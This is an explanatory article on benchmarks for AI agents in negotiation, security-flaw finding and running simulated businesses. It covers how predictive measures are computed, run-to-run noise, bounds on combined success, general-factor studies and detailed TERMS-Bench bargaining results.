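# Benchmarks for AI agents in economic tasks: negotiation, finding security vulnerabilities, and running a business

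## What these benchmarks test and what it means to predict one score from another

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as e-mail, a web browser or a code terminal. A language model on its own only answers a prompt with text. An agent works in a loop, which *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes as planning, acting and then reflecting on the result. The model outputs a step, a program carries it out and returns the result to the model as text, and the model outputs the next step. The software that runs this loop and gives the model its tools, memory and standing instructions is called the harness (some papers say scaffold).

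A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, which lets people compare agents. Researchers have built separate benchmarks for negotiating, looking for security flaws and running simulated businesses. It is unclear whether a good score on one of them helps a buyer predict how well an agent will do a job that needs several of these abilities at once.

Every such score depends on both the model and the harness. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran the same models in two harnesses on 500 software-repair tasks. In a minimal harness, Devstral-2, a model from the French company Mistral, solved about twice as many tasks as DeepSWE-preview (63.5 versus 31.4 percent). In a harness with more features, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used in its training, the two models solved about the same number (34.9 versus 34.4 percent).

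### Why bargaining, security and business

An agent running a small online shop would have to bargain with suppliers, who open with a higher price than they would accept. It would also have to find and fix vulnerabilities, which are flaws in its website's code that could let a stranger read customer records or issue himself refunds. And it would have to set prices, reorder stock before it runs out, and keep enough cash to pay next month's bills.

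Each of these abilities matters beyond small shops. Negotiation is part of procurement, contracting, pricing and logistics, according to *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Finding security vulnerabilities matters for smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money. They routinely secure more than $100 billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), and a bug in one can let a thief take its whole balance.

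Agent benchmarks test management far less than its economic weight would suggest. Zora Z. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford matched more than 10,000 examples from 43 agent benchmarks to US occupations. According to *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of that study, 8,622 examples fell under computer and mathematical jobs and 676 under management, although US managers earn more than twice as much in total as computer and mathematical workers. No single benchmark covered half of the work activities people do at a computer.

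### Single tests, batteries and combined tasks

A single-capability test, such as TERMS-Bench, measures one ability and requires little else. In TERMS-Bench, the agent haggles over a price with a simulated counterpart that follows fixed rules, and Zhang and colleagues score the agent mainly by its share of the surplus. Suppose a supplier will accept $60 or more and a shop will pay up to $100. These limits are their reservation prices, and the $40 between them is the surplus. A deal at $70 gives the shop $30 of the $40, or 75 percent.

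Security tests usually split the work into stages. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 real software systems with 40 vulnerabilities for which organisations had paid outside finders between $10 and $30,485. The agent has to detect a flaw, exploit one described to it, or repair one, and its successes are given a dollar value based on those payments. EVMbench has the same three stages for smart contracts, with 117 vulnerabilities from 40 audits.

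A battery is several separate tests under one name, each with its own score. In Fish, Shephard and colleagues' *EconEvals* (2025), the agent buys equipment on a budget in one test, assigns workers to tasks in another and sets prices in a third. Each test runs for 100 periods, and the researchers know the best possible action in each, so they can measure how far the agent fell short. The OPPO AI Agent Team's *EcoGym* (2026) is also a battery, with a vending business scored by net worth, a freelance career scored by income and an online platform scored by daily users. An agent can do well on every part of a battery without weighing one part against another.

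An agent succeeds at a combined task only if several of its capabilities work together. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. According to the research group Epoch AI, the agent's work includes managing inventory, orders, pricing, supplier negotiation and disruptions, all of which affect one bank balance. Poor bargaining and poor stock-keeping both lower that balance, so a reader cannot tell from the balance alone which one caused a low score. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a larger business, a software company that the agent runs for 500 simulated days with 34 tools. The agent also negotiates contracts with big customers. *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) puts 20 models into one market, where they bid for stock at auction and then compete on price and advertising slogans.

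In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents come up with businesses and run them on the open internet with real money. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000, a bank account, card payments and web hosting.

| Suite | Task for the agent | Unit of score | Capabilities needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' TERMS-Bench | Haggle over one price with a rule-based counterpart | Share of surplus | Negotiation |
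| Zhang and colleagues' BountyBench | Detect, exploit or repair flaws in 25 real systems | Success rate; dollar value of the bounties | Security |
| OpenAI's EVMbench | Detect, repair or exploit flaws in smart contracts | Share of vulnerabilities found, repaired or exploited | Security |
| Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending machine for a year | Final bank balance in dollars | Business, negotiation |
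| Fish and colleagues' EconEvals | Buy, schedule and price in three separate tests | Closeness to the known optimum | Business, one piece at a time |
| Zheng and colleagues' Market-Bench | Bid for stock, then sell it against 19 rival models | Mainly profit | Business |
| *EcoGym* | Run a vending business, a freelance career and a platform, separately | Net worth; income; daily users | Business |
| Chen and colleagues' CEO-Bench | Run a simulated software company for 500 days | Final cash in dollars | Business, negotiation |
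| Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench | Invent and run real businesses | Profit in dollars | Business |

No row has all three capabilities, and as of early December 2026 no published suite seems to combine them in one task. The closest is probably *WeClawArena* (2026), a set of 124 tasks that includes bargaining, bidding, trading and shared software work. Each task has one harmless version and four versions under attack, for 620 in all. But bargaining and software work are in separate tasks, and the security tested is whether the agent resists manipulation and protects private data, which is a different skill from finding a flaw in code. In *CEO Arena*, by Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026), eight simulated companies compete over pricing, procurement, marketing, research and service, none of which is security work. The real businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench have websites that somebody could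 break into, so a flaw could in principle cost them money, but a profit figure would not show whether the agent had guarded against it.

Nobody has yet been able to check directly whether separate scores in negotiation, security and business predict success at a job that needs all three skills. The available evidence comes from tasks that combine two of them and from studies of other abilities.

### How to measure a prediction

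One reason to predict a model's score on an agent benchmark is that running the benchmark can cost thousands of dollars and take days, while short single-skill tests are cheap. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), who make this point in *PACE*, distinguish forecasting the score a model will get from forecasting which of two models will do better, two goals that are easy to confuse.

To illustrate how the usual measures work, suppose four models have run a simulated shop. Models A and B come from developer X, and C and D from developer Y. A researcher fits a rule that predicts the shop's final balance from a model's bargaining score, using only X's models, and tests it on Y's. The researcher then fits the rule using only Y's models and tests it on X's.

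| Model | Developer | Actual balance | Average of the other developer's models | Forecast from bargaining scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | $4,000 | $9,000 | $6,000 |
| B | X | $6,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |
| C | Y | $8,000 | $5,000 | $11,000 |
| D | Y | $10,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |

Rank correlation (Spearman's rho) compares only the order of the models. It ranges from -1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. With n models and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The forecasts wrongly put C above D but are otherwise in the right order, so two models are each off by one rank, Σd² is 2, and rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A rank correlation is hard to interpret without the number of models. Four models can be ordered in only 24 ways, and four of those give a rho of at least 0.8, so a random ordering would do this well one time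 in six.

Mean absolute error is the average size of the miss, in the units of the score. The forecasts are wrong by $2,000, $2,000, $3,000 and nothing, which averages $1,750. Whether that is good depends on how much the models differ in the first place, and Q² deals with this by comparing the forecasts with a lazy guess. In the form that Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, use, the lazy guess is the average of the models that went into fitting the rule:

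Q² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared errors of the lazy guess)

In thousands of dollars, the squared forecast errors add up to 4 + 4 + 9 + 0 = 17. The lazy guess misses by 5, 3, 3 and 5, so its squared errors add up to 68. Q² is therefore 1 − 17/68 = 0.75, so forecasting from the bargaining scores removed three quarters of the lazy guess's squared error. A Q² of 0 means the forecasts did no better than the lazy guess, and a negative value means they did worse. If the rule had forecast $5,000 too much for every model, the order would be perfect and rho would be 1, but the squared errors would add up to 100 and Q² would be about −0.47. A buyer could still use that rule to pick the best model, but not to predict whether the shop will cover its rent.

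There is a case for caring mostly about how models rank. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that leaderboard rankings hold up better than absolute scores when test conditions change, and adds that stretching or shifting the whole scale does not change the ranking. But the second argument holds only if the distortion affects all models alike, and a change of harness affected Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview differently.

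Held-out prediction, used in the example above, tests a forecasting rule on models that were not used to fit it. This matters because these studies have few models and many possible predictors. Song and colleagues had 14 models and tens of thousands of candidate test questions, so many that some combination of questions would match almost any set of 14 scores. They left out one model at a time, fitted the rule to the rest, and forecast the missing model's score.

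A stricter version leaves out a whole model family, meaning every model from one developer or lineage. Guo and colleagues do this with 15 model services from eight families, because relatives may share architecture, training data and later training. In the invented example, leaving out only model A would keep its sibling B in the fitting data, and the lazy guess for A would improve from $9,000 to $8,000 without any insight into bargaining. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) reports that, in most of its data sets of ordinary, non-agent tests, forecasts for an unseen family were worse than forecasts in the usual cross-validation. The right version depends on the use, because leaving out single models is a fair imitation of forecasting the next release from a known developer, while leaving out families is closer to forecasting for a newcomer.

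### Why one run is weak evidence

All these measures treat the scores as fixed, but an agent can get different results on the same task. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each combination of model, harness and randomness setting ten times. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the randomness of the model's word choice to zero did not eliminate the variation, since rounding and the way servers group requests still vary. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies.

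In that study, the standard deviation of a single run's score was typically about 1.5 points. If two agents each get one run, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a lead of 3 points could easily be luck. If each agent's score is averaged over five runs, that standard deviation falls to a little under 1 point.

Those figures are averages over 500 tasks, which evens out much of the random variation. A simulated business is one long task, and an early mistake can affect everything after it. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, includes an expense-reimbursement task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Either model could look better, depending on the run. Because of this kind of variation, Andon Labs averages five runs per model in Vending-Bench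 2. Even so, second and third place on its leaderboard are only about $245 apart, and each has a listed error margin of more than $1,000.

An average score also doesn't show how reliably an agent can repeat a task, which a shop owner would want to know. In one of the harnesses, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9 percent at least once but only 15.5 percent all five times. Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, describes a Microsoft test that checks whether an agent can do the same job twenty times in a row. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time would do this about 12 percent of the time.

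This noise limits how well one score can predict another. If skill at bargaining and skill at running a shop were perfectly correlated across models, but luck accounted for a fifth of the variance in each score, the correlation between the two scores would be about 0.8 on average, and lower with more luck. A weak correlation between two benchmarks may therefore mean that they measure different abilities, or just that each agent had too few runs.

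## Why separate scores may not add up

Even if a buyer had enough test runs to know exactly how often an agent succeeded at bargaining, planning and security, the buyer could not work out how often it would get a whole job right. Multiplying the three rates is correct only if success at each part of the job is independent of success at the others, and the buyer cannot check this by testing each skill separately.

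### What three pass rates allow

Suppose an agent sets up 100 small online shops. For each one, it has to agree an acceptable price with a supplier, draw up a workable stock plan and fix a flaw in the website. The shop fails if any of these goes wrong. The agent succeeds at bargaining in 90 shops, planning in 80 and security in 70.

If the stages are independent, meaning that passing one doesn't change the chance of passing another, the agent gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 percent, of the shops right. But the same shops might be hard at every stage. In the best case, the 10 shops that fail at bargaining are among the 20 that fail at planning, and those 20 are among the 30 that fail at security. Then 70 shops succeed, which is the most possible, since 30 fail at security regardless. In the worst case, every failure falls on a different shop, so 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 shops fail and 40 succeed.

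For k stages with pass rates p₁ to pₖ, the same reasoning gives what mathematicians call the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ joint success ≤ the smallest of p₁ to pₖ

The range of possible overall success rates widens quickly as the number of stages grows. If an agent passes each of ten stages 90 percent of the time, it will pass all ten 35 percent of the time if the stages are independent, but the rate could be anywhere from 0 to 90 percent if they are not.

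In most real work, the overall success rate is probably higher than the figure you get by multiplying the average pass rates for each stage, because some jobs are harder at every stage. Suppose half the shops are easy, with pass rates of 98, 95 and 90 percent at the three stages, and half are hard, with 82, 65 and 50 percent. The averages are 90, 80 and 70 percent, which multiply to 50 percent. But even if the stages are independent within each half, the agent succeeds with 84 percent of the easy shops and 27 percent of the hard ones, or 55 percent overall.

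A buyer can't even be sure which agent would complete more shops. A second agent that passes the three stages 85, 75 and 65 percent of the time is worse at every stage, but it could complete anywhere from 25 to 65 percent of shops, which may be more than the first. Researchers could narrow these ranges by putting the same jobs through every stage and recording which stages each one failed. Nobody can do this with the published scores from TERMS-Bench and BountyBench, because the two benchmarks have no jobs in common.

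The upper bound also means that improving a strong stage may achieve little. In the example, it would stay at 70 percent even if bargaining were perfect. *STaD* (2026), a study that gives models help with some of the skills a problem needs, found a similar case. Models that got help with two skills succeeded 44 percent of the time, nearly twice as often as models that got help only with the earlier skill.

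### What can push the result outside the bounds

The bounds hold only if each stage goes as well inside the job as it did in its own test. There are several reasons why it might not.

A bargaining test makes it clear that the agent has to bargain, and a security test makes it clear that there is probably a flaw to find. An agent running a shop has to work out for itself when to do either. If it checks the website's code in only half of the shops, its pass rate at that stage falls from 70 to 35 percent. Overall success then cannot exceed 35 percent, which is below the supposed minimum of 40.

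Skills can also interfere with each other even when the model chooses the right ones. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) taught small language models simple edits to a record, such as changing a name or a total, and stored each edit as a separate block of learned inputs. The comparison covered only pairs of edits that a model got right at least 90 percent of the time when doing each alone. If combining the edits didn't affect either one, the model would get both right at least 80 percent of the time. When the model had to apply both at once, average accuracy was between 1.1 and 7.6 percent, depending on the model. When it did the first edit, wrote out the result and then did the second, accuracy was at least 99 percent.

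This probably overstates the danger for current agents, which are much larger models, usually get their skills as written instructions, and routinely write out results between steps. With written instructions, the largest model in the study did about as well in one go as in two on 17 of 29 pairs. But the lower bound clearly isn't guaranteed to hold.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained a small model on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list. The model often got better at these, but hardly any better at sequences that mixed insertions with deletions. Training on whole sequences improved both. So training a model on the kind of task in a single-capability test may raise its score a lot while its performance on tasks that combine capabilities stays the same.

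Information can also get lost between stages. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic. To add 1160 and 2245, a model might split the numbers into blocks and correctly find that 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105. Joining these answers gives 33105 instead of 3405, because the model didn't carry the 1 from the second block to the first. Similarly, an agent running a shop might negotiate an excellent price on 5,000 cans when the shop has room for only 500.

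Agents on long jobs can also lose information in a more ordinary way. A model can only take in so much text at once, so a harness may replace the older part of the record with a summary. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, warns that such summaries can silently drop safety constraints from the original instructions. A summary limited to what seems relevant to the task may omit a rule that never comes up until the agent breaks it. A short bargaining test would not reveal this problem, since the original instructions are still in view when it ends.

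Retries raise an agent's chance of success. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) considers a problem with two independent parts, each with a 50 percent chance of success. One attempt at the whole problem has a 25 percent chance of success, and a second attempt raises this to 1 − 0.75² = 44 percent. If the agent can instead retry each part once, each part has a 75 percent chance of success and the whole problem has a 56 percent chance, which is above the 50 percent ceiling for a single attempt. In the shop example, one independent retry at each stage would raise the pass rates to 99, 96 and 91 percent, and joint success to 86 percent.

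That is optimistic, because an agent that fails a task often fails it again. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, allowing five attempts raised DeepSWE-preview's success rate from 34 to 53 percent. It would have reached 88 percent if every attempt at every task had the same 34 percent chance of success. Retrying also requires the agent to notice that it failed, and some failures can't be undone. For example, a supplier who has ended negotiations may not return, and stolen money may not be recovered.

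### Small errors over many steps

A business that runs for months involves thousands of steps rather than three. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it will do so 90 percent of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find how many steps H an agent can take before its chance of a clean run falls to s, if its accuracy per step is p:

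H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with a 99 percent chance of getting each step right has a 50 percent chance of completing 69 steps without an error. An agent with a 99.9 percent chance per step can attempt 693 steps with the same odds. A buyer could easily miss this tenfold difference in a short test, because the weaker agent would get a perfect score on 100 one-step questions 37 percent of the time.

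The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that one mistake ruins the job. Both assumptions are doubtful, and they err in opposite directions.

Accuracy can fall as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that paired words with numbers, then showed them the words one at a time and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through fifteen steps without a mistake. When the researchers edited the record of earlier answers to include more wrong ones, the models made more mistakes later. Earlier wrong answers did not have this effect on models that reason at length before answering. Leading agents now generally reason this way, so the effect may matter less for them than it did for older models.

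However, agents correct many of their mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 1,403 errors in 1,259 records of agents using websites and office software. The agents recovered from 725 of them, or 52 percent, without help and often within a few steps. If an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time repaired 52 percent of its errors, its chance of completing 100 steps with no unrepaired errors would rise from 37 to 62 percent. If it repaired 90 percent, it would do as well as an agent that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time and repairs none of its errors. But recovery rates vary a lot. In the web tasks, which used a different model and harness from the desktop tasks, the agent recovered from only 66 of 201 errors, or 33 percent.

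The philosopher Toby Ord has tried to infer the overall pattern from tests by the research organisation METR, which gave agents tasks of different lengths (length here means how long the task takes a human). In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human work, so that doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. In February 2026, after another researcher had refitted the data, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the idea. The failure rate seems to fall as the task proceeds. If T is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, its success rate at length t is

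0.5 raised to the power (t/T)ᵏ

where k = 1 means a constant failure rate and a lower k means a rate that falls with time. The estimates are about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans, which imply the following success rates.

| Task length | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of T | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| T | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice T | 25% | 35% | 41% |
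| Ten times T | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The curve is least certain at high success rates, which matter most to a business owner. According to Ord, another formula fits slightly better and gives an estimate about twenty times higher for the task length at which agents succeed 99 percent of the time. A failure rate that falls as a task goes on also doesn't prove that agents recover from mistakes. Mixing easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern, because agents tend to fail the hard ones early.

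### The task decides what a skill is worth

So far we have treated each job as either a success or a failure, but a business is usually scored in dollars. Its score therefore depends on how much money each skill brings in, which varies by business.

A shop that sells 20 items a day at $2.50 each and pays a daily fee of $2 earns $18 a day if it buys each item for $1.50, and $24 if it buys each for $1.20. A 20 percent lower purchase price therefore raises profit by a third. If the supplier would have accepted $1.00 and the shop would have paid up to $2.00, the shop wins 50 percent of the surplus at $1.50 and 80 percent at $1.20. The owner could not work out from those percentages alone that the lower price adds $6 a day to profit.

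The $6 also depends on the agent's other skills. If the agent keeps running out of stock and sells only 10 items a day, the same discount is worth $3. Good stock-keeping makes bargaining more valuable, so no fixed weight for a bargaining score could be right for every agent. If competition forces the selling price down to $1.80, the discount raises daily profit from $4 to $10, which might decide whether the shop survives.

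Security is harder to value in this way because most days it earns nothing. If a customer used a flaw in the code to issue himself $540 in refunds, the business would lose 30 days' profit at $18 a day. If nobody used the flaw, an agent that had never looked at the code would finish with the same balance as one that had fixed the flaw.

### The case for a general factor

Separate scores can still be useful for ranking models. If newer and larger models are better at nearly everything, the model that bargains better will usually also plan better and run a business better. Suppose an older model passes the three stages at 70, 60 and 50 percent. Its joint success rate is between 0 and 50 percent, compared with 40 to 70 percent for the newer model in the first example. These ranges overlap only slightly, so the newer model will almost certainly have the higher joint success rate.

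In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed a similar pattern in people. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single factor, g, contributed to performance on all of them. Researchers have since looked for such a factor in language models by measuring how much of the variation in scores across many tests can be explained by one number per model.

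A single factor usually accounts for much of the variance in language models' test scores. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that one factor accounted for 66 percent, compared with 40 to 50 percent in typical human studies. They declined to call it general intelligence, partly because the tests were rather similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90 percent for 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. Some of that reflects progress over time, but the figure was still 77 percent after Krakauer removed the trend.

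Krakauer nevertheless argues that models are becoming more specialised. On a set of four tests, the main factor accounted for 92 percent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among those from late 2024 onwards. The second group has only four models, too few to show much. Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the five-test scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because when five tests count about equally towards a common factor, subtracting it forces the average remaining correlation to be close to −0.25. The pairs of tests that still correlated positively are more informative. Hard mathematics was paired with hard science, and simple arithmetic problems with coding.

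Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider set of benchmarks, including several for agents, and finds that the main factor accounts for only about half the variance. A weaker second factor separates models that are good at agent tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, typically Anthropic's Claude models, from models with the opposite profile. Epoch AI considers two explanations for the main factor. One underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may be working on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but only the first explanation gives a buyer much reason to expect good results on an unusual job that no developer trained for.

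A bargaining test is worth running to predict a shop's profits only if it adds something to what a general factor already predicts. Suppose one factor accounts for 75 percent of the variance in every test and nothing else connects them. Any two tests would then correlate at 0.75, so a mathematics test would predict the shop's profits as well as a bargaining test would.

An agent's performance also depends on its harness. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) gives each model one ability score and each harness another. It adds the two and subtracts the task's difficulty to predict whether the agent will succeed. This is a convenient way to combine results from different coding benchmarks, but it assumes that a good harness helps every model equally. Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview are a counterexample, since one was far ahead of the other in a minimal harness but they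 were level in a different harness.

### Why correlations shrink among the leading models

Studies of a general factor usually include models of very different quality, while a buyer usually chooses among a few of the best. Test scores correlate less within such a narrow group, even if the relationship between the tests is the same. Statisticians call this range restriction.

Suppose a bargaining score and a shop's profit correlate at r over all models, and put both on a scale where their standard deviation is 1. The bargaining score then explains r² of the variance in profit, and the other 1 − r² comes from other things. Now keep only the leading models, whose bargaining scores have a standard deviation of u instead of 1. The explained variance shrinks to u²r², but the rest stays at 1 − r². The correlation within the group is the square root of the explained share:

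r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

With r = 0.90 and u = 0.3, this is 0.27 / √0.263, or about 0.53. If the scores follow a normal distribution and their correlation is 0.90, the better bargainer of two randomly chosen models also runs its shop better 86 percent of the time. At a correlation of 0.53, this falls to 68 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance.

The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter everywhere, which is unlikely to be exactly true of benchmark scores. But the effect is real, and Epoch AI warns about it in its own figures. The median rank correlation between its benchmarks is 0.73 overall, 0.79 within a category such as coding, and 0.68 across categories. Some of these benchmarks have results for models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Range restriction might also explain part of the drop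 that Krakauer found among recent models, even if those models are no more specialised than earlier ones.

Specialities matter most when overall scores are close, because even a modest one can reverse two models' order on a particular job. Claude models tend to do better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than their overall scores suggest, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). In September 2026, Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first overall, with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. Astra also set a record in mathematics but did not lead in software engineering.

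## Controlled tests of negotiation

The simplest bargaining score, the share of negotiations that end in a deal, differs little among the leading models, so it is not very useful for comparing them.

### What a negotiation score measures

In the earlier example of a supplier with a limit of $60 and a shop with a limit of $100, a deal at $70 gave the shop 75 percent of the surplus. A deal at $99 would give it only 2.5 percent, but the deal rate would be 100 percent in both cases. If the supplier's limit were $110, no price would suit both sides, so a higher deal rate would mean worse bargaining.

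If a failed negotiation counts as zero, an agent's average share of the surplus is its deal rate multiplied by its average share in the deals it closes. A buyer that always settles at $80 gets 50 percent, while one that holds out for $65 and loses four deals in ten averages 0.6 × 87.5, or 52.5 percent. Their scores are almost equal, but the second buyer would leave a shop without stock four times in ten unless the shop had another supplier.

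Percentages from different studies may also be on different scales. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), which trains small models to bargain, scores one task on the range between the two reservation prices and another on the range between the seller's listing price and the buyer's target price. If the listing price is $90 and the target is $65, a deal at $80 gives the buyer 40 percent on the second scale and 50 percent on the first.

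When a deal covers more than price, its terms can raise or lower the total surplus. If a shop cares most about fast delivery and its supplier cares most about early payment, both gain by trading one for the other. *Mind or Message?* (2026) describes 160 such negotiations between language models. The models almost always reached agreement, but they lost 20.5 percent of the combined value available to the two sides. In 76.6 percent of deals, they missed an issue on which both sides wanted the same thing.

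In early tests, models mostly bargained with one another, as four models did in the 2024 NegotiationArena study. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that models in another 2024 study often accepted dominated offers. Zhang and colleagues, who built TERMS-Bench, object that such results don't separate the agent's skill from its counterpart's habits. They replaced the second model with a program, while other researchers have kept a model as the counterpart or used people.

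### TERMS-Bench: bargaining with a script

At the start of each negotiation in TERMS-Bench, the program draws a hidden type, which consists of its reservation price, its urgency (a number from 0 to 1) and its stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The agent knows only its own reservation price. The two sides then alternate offers for up to ten rounds, and neither may take back a concession. On each turn, the agent names a price, accepts or walks away. It also writes a message and reports its estimate of the hidden type.

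The counterpart's pricing rule is simple enough to follow by hand. If the counterpart is a seller, each new offer moves a fraction λ of the way from its last price towards its reservation price:

new price = last price − λ × (last price − reservation price) + random noise

A seller with a limit of $60 that last asked for $90 and has a λ of 0.2 will ask for about $84 next. Urgency and a conciliatory stance raise λ. An aggressive stance lowers it, and a large concession by the agent can too, so the seller tends to concede less to an eager buyer. A language model, GPT-5.2, then puts the move into words but cannot change the price.

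The negotiations take place under three economic regimes. In the overlap regime, some prices are acceptable to both sides, so a deal is possible. The urgency-shift regime has the same range of prices but puts the counterpart under more time pressure, which a good bargainer could exploit. In the no-deal regime, the seller's limit is above the buyer's, so the agent should walk away.

Counterparts come from six families that differ in how they behave. Candid and Taciturn counterparts act mainly on their hidden type, while Expressive and Strategic ones react more to the agent's latest move. Messages from Candid and Expressive counterparts contain useful hints about their stance, while those from Taciturn and Strategic counterparts contain few. The other two families are stress tests. Stochastic counterparts have noisy prices and weak hints, and Adversarial counterparts bargain hard. Every agent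 faces the same 1,800 negotiations, 100 for each combination of regime and family, with each 100 split evenly between buying and selling.

Zhang and colleagues report results on four axes and do not merge them into one score:

- Terminal value is the share of the surplus the agent wins when a deal is possible.
- Agreement calibration covers how often the agent closes possible deals, how good those deals are, and how often it agrees when it should have walked away.
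- Opponent modelling is the error in the agent's estimates of the hidden type.
- Protocol compliance is how often the agent makes an invalid move or breaks its own price limit.

The test covered 13 models, all from spring 2026 or earlier, and three fixed negotiating rules. Under the best of these rules, each offer moves 30 percent of the remaining distance to the negotiator's limit.

| Agent | Possible deals closed | Share of surplus | Error about hidden type | Negotiations with a critical violation |
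|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% | 0.222 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% | 0.218 | 1.33% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 66.0% | 0.229 | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8% | 64.0% | 0.260 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 63.9% | 0.271 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.5% | 61.8% | 0.228 | 0.61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% | 0.228 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2% | 60.4% | 0.237 | 2.06% |
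| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.1% | 0.212 | 1.50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 97.1% | 59.7% | 0.236 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.1% | 0.242 | 0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% | 0.247 | 0.06% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% | 0.251 | 0% |
| Fixed rule, 30% steps | 99.9% | 38.7% | none reported | 0% |

Every model except GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, closed at least 95 percent of the possible deals. These 12 models won between 52 and 69 percent of the surplus. The rank correlation between their deal rates and their shares of the surplus is about −0.2, so a buyer who picked a model by its deal rate would have done no better than chance. Doubao closed the most deals but won the smallest share of the surplus. The 30 percent rule closed as many deals as Doubao, so a deal rate near 100 percent requires no skill.

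Differences of a point or two in the surplus column mean little, since each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. But Opus 4.7 scored lower than the older Opus 4.6 by more than that, so a newer model from the same developer does not always bargain better, although GPT-5.5 did improve on GPT-5.4.

The models also rarely accepted a deal when they should have walked away. In 600 no-deal negotiations each, 12 of the 13 never agreed to a price, and Qwen3.6-Plus agreed once.

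### Reading the other side and acting on it

Grok 4.20 estimated its counterpart's hidden type most accurately but ranked ninth by share of surplus. To find out why good estimates might not help, Zhang and colleagues compared each model with an approximately optimal policy for their simulator. They then reran negotiations, telling the agent either the exact probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to each hidden type or the counterpart's actual type.

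Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities closed only 1 percent of its gap to the best policy, and revealing the type closed the rest, so its problem was deciding what to do under uncertainty. GPT-4o-mini had a much larger gap, and 98 percent of it remained even with full information, so it mostly failed to use the information it had. The same distinction between understanding the other party and deciding how to act appears in the title of *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026).

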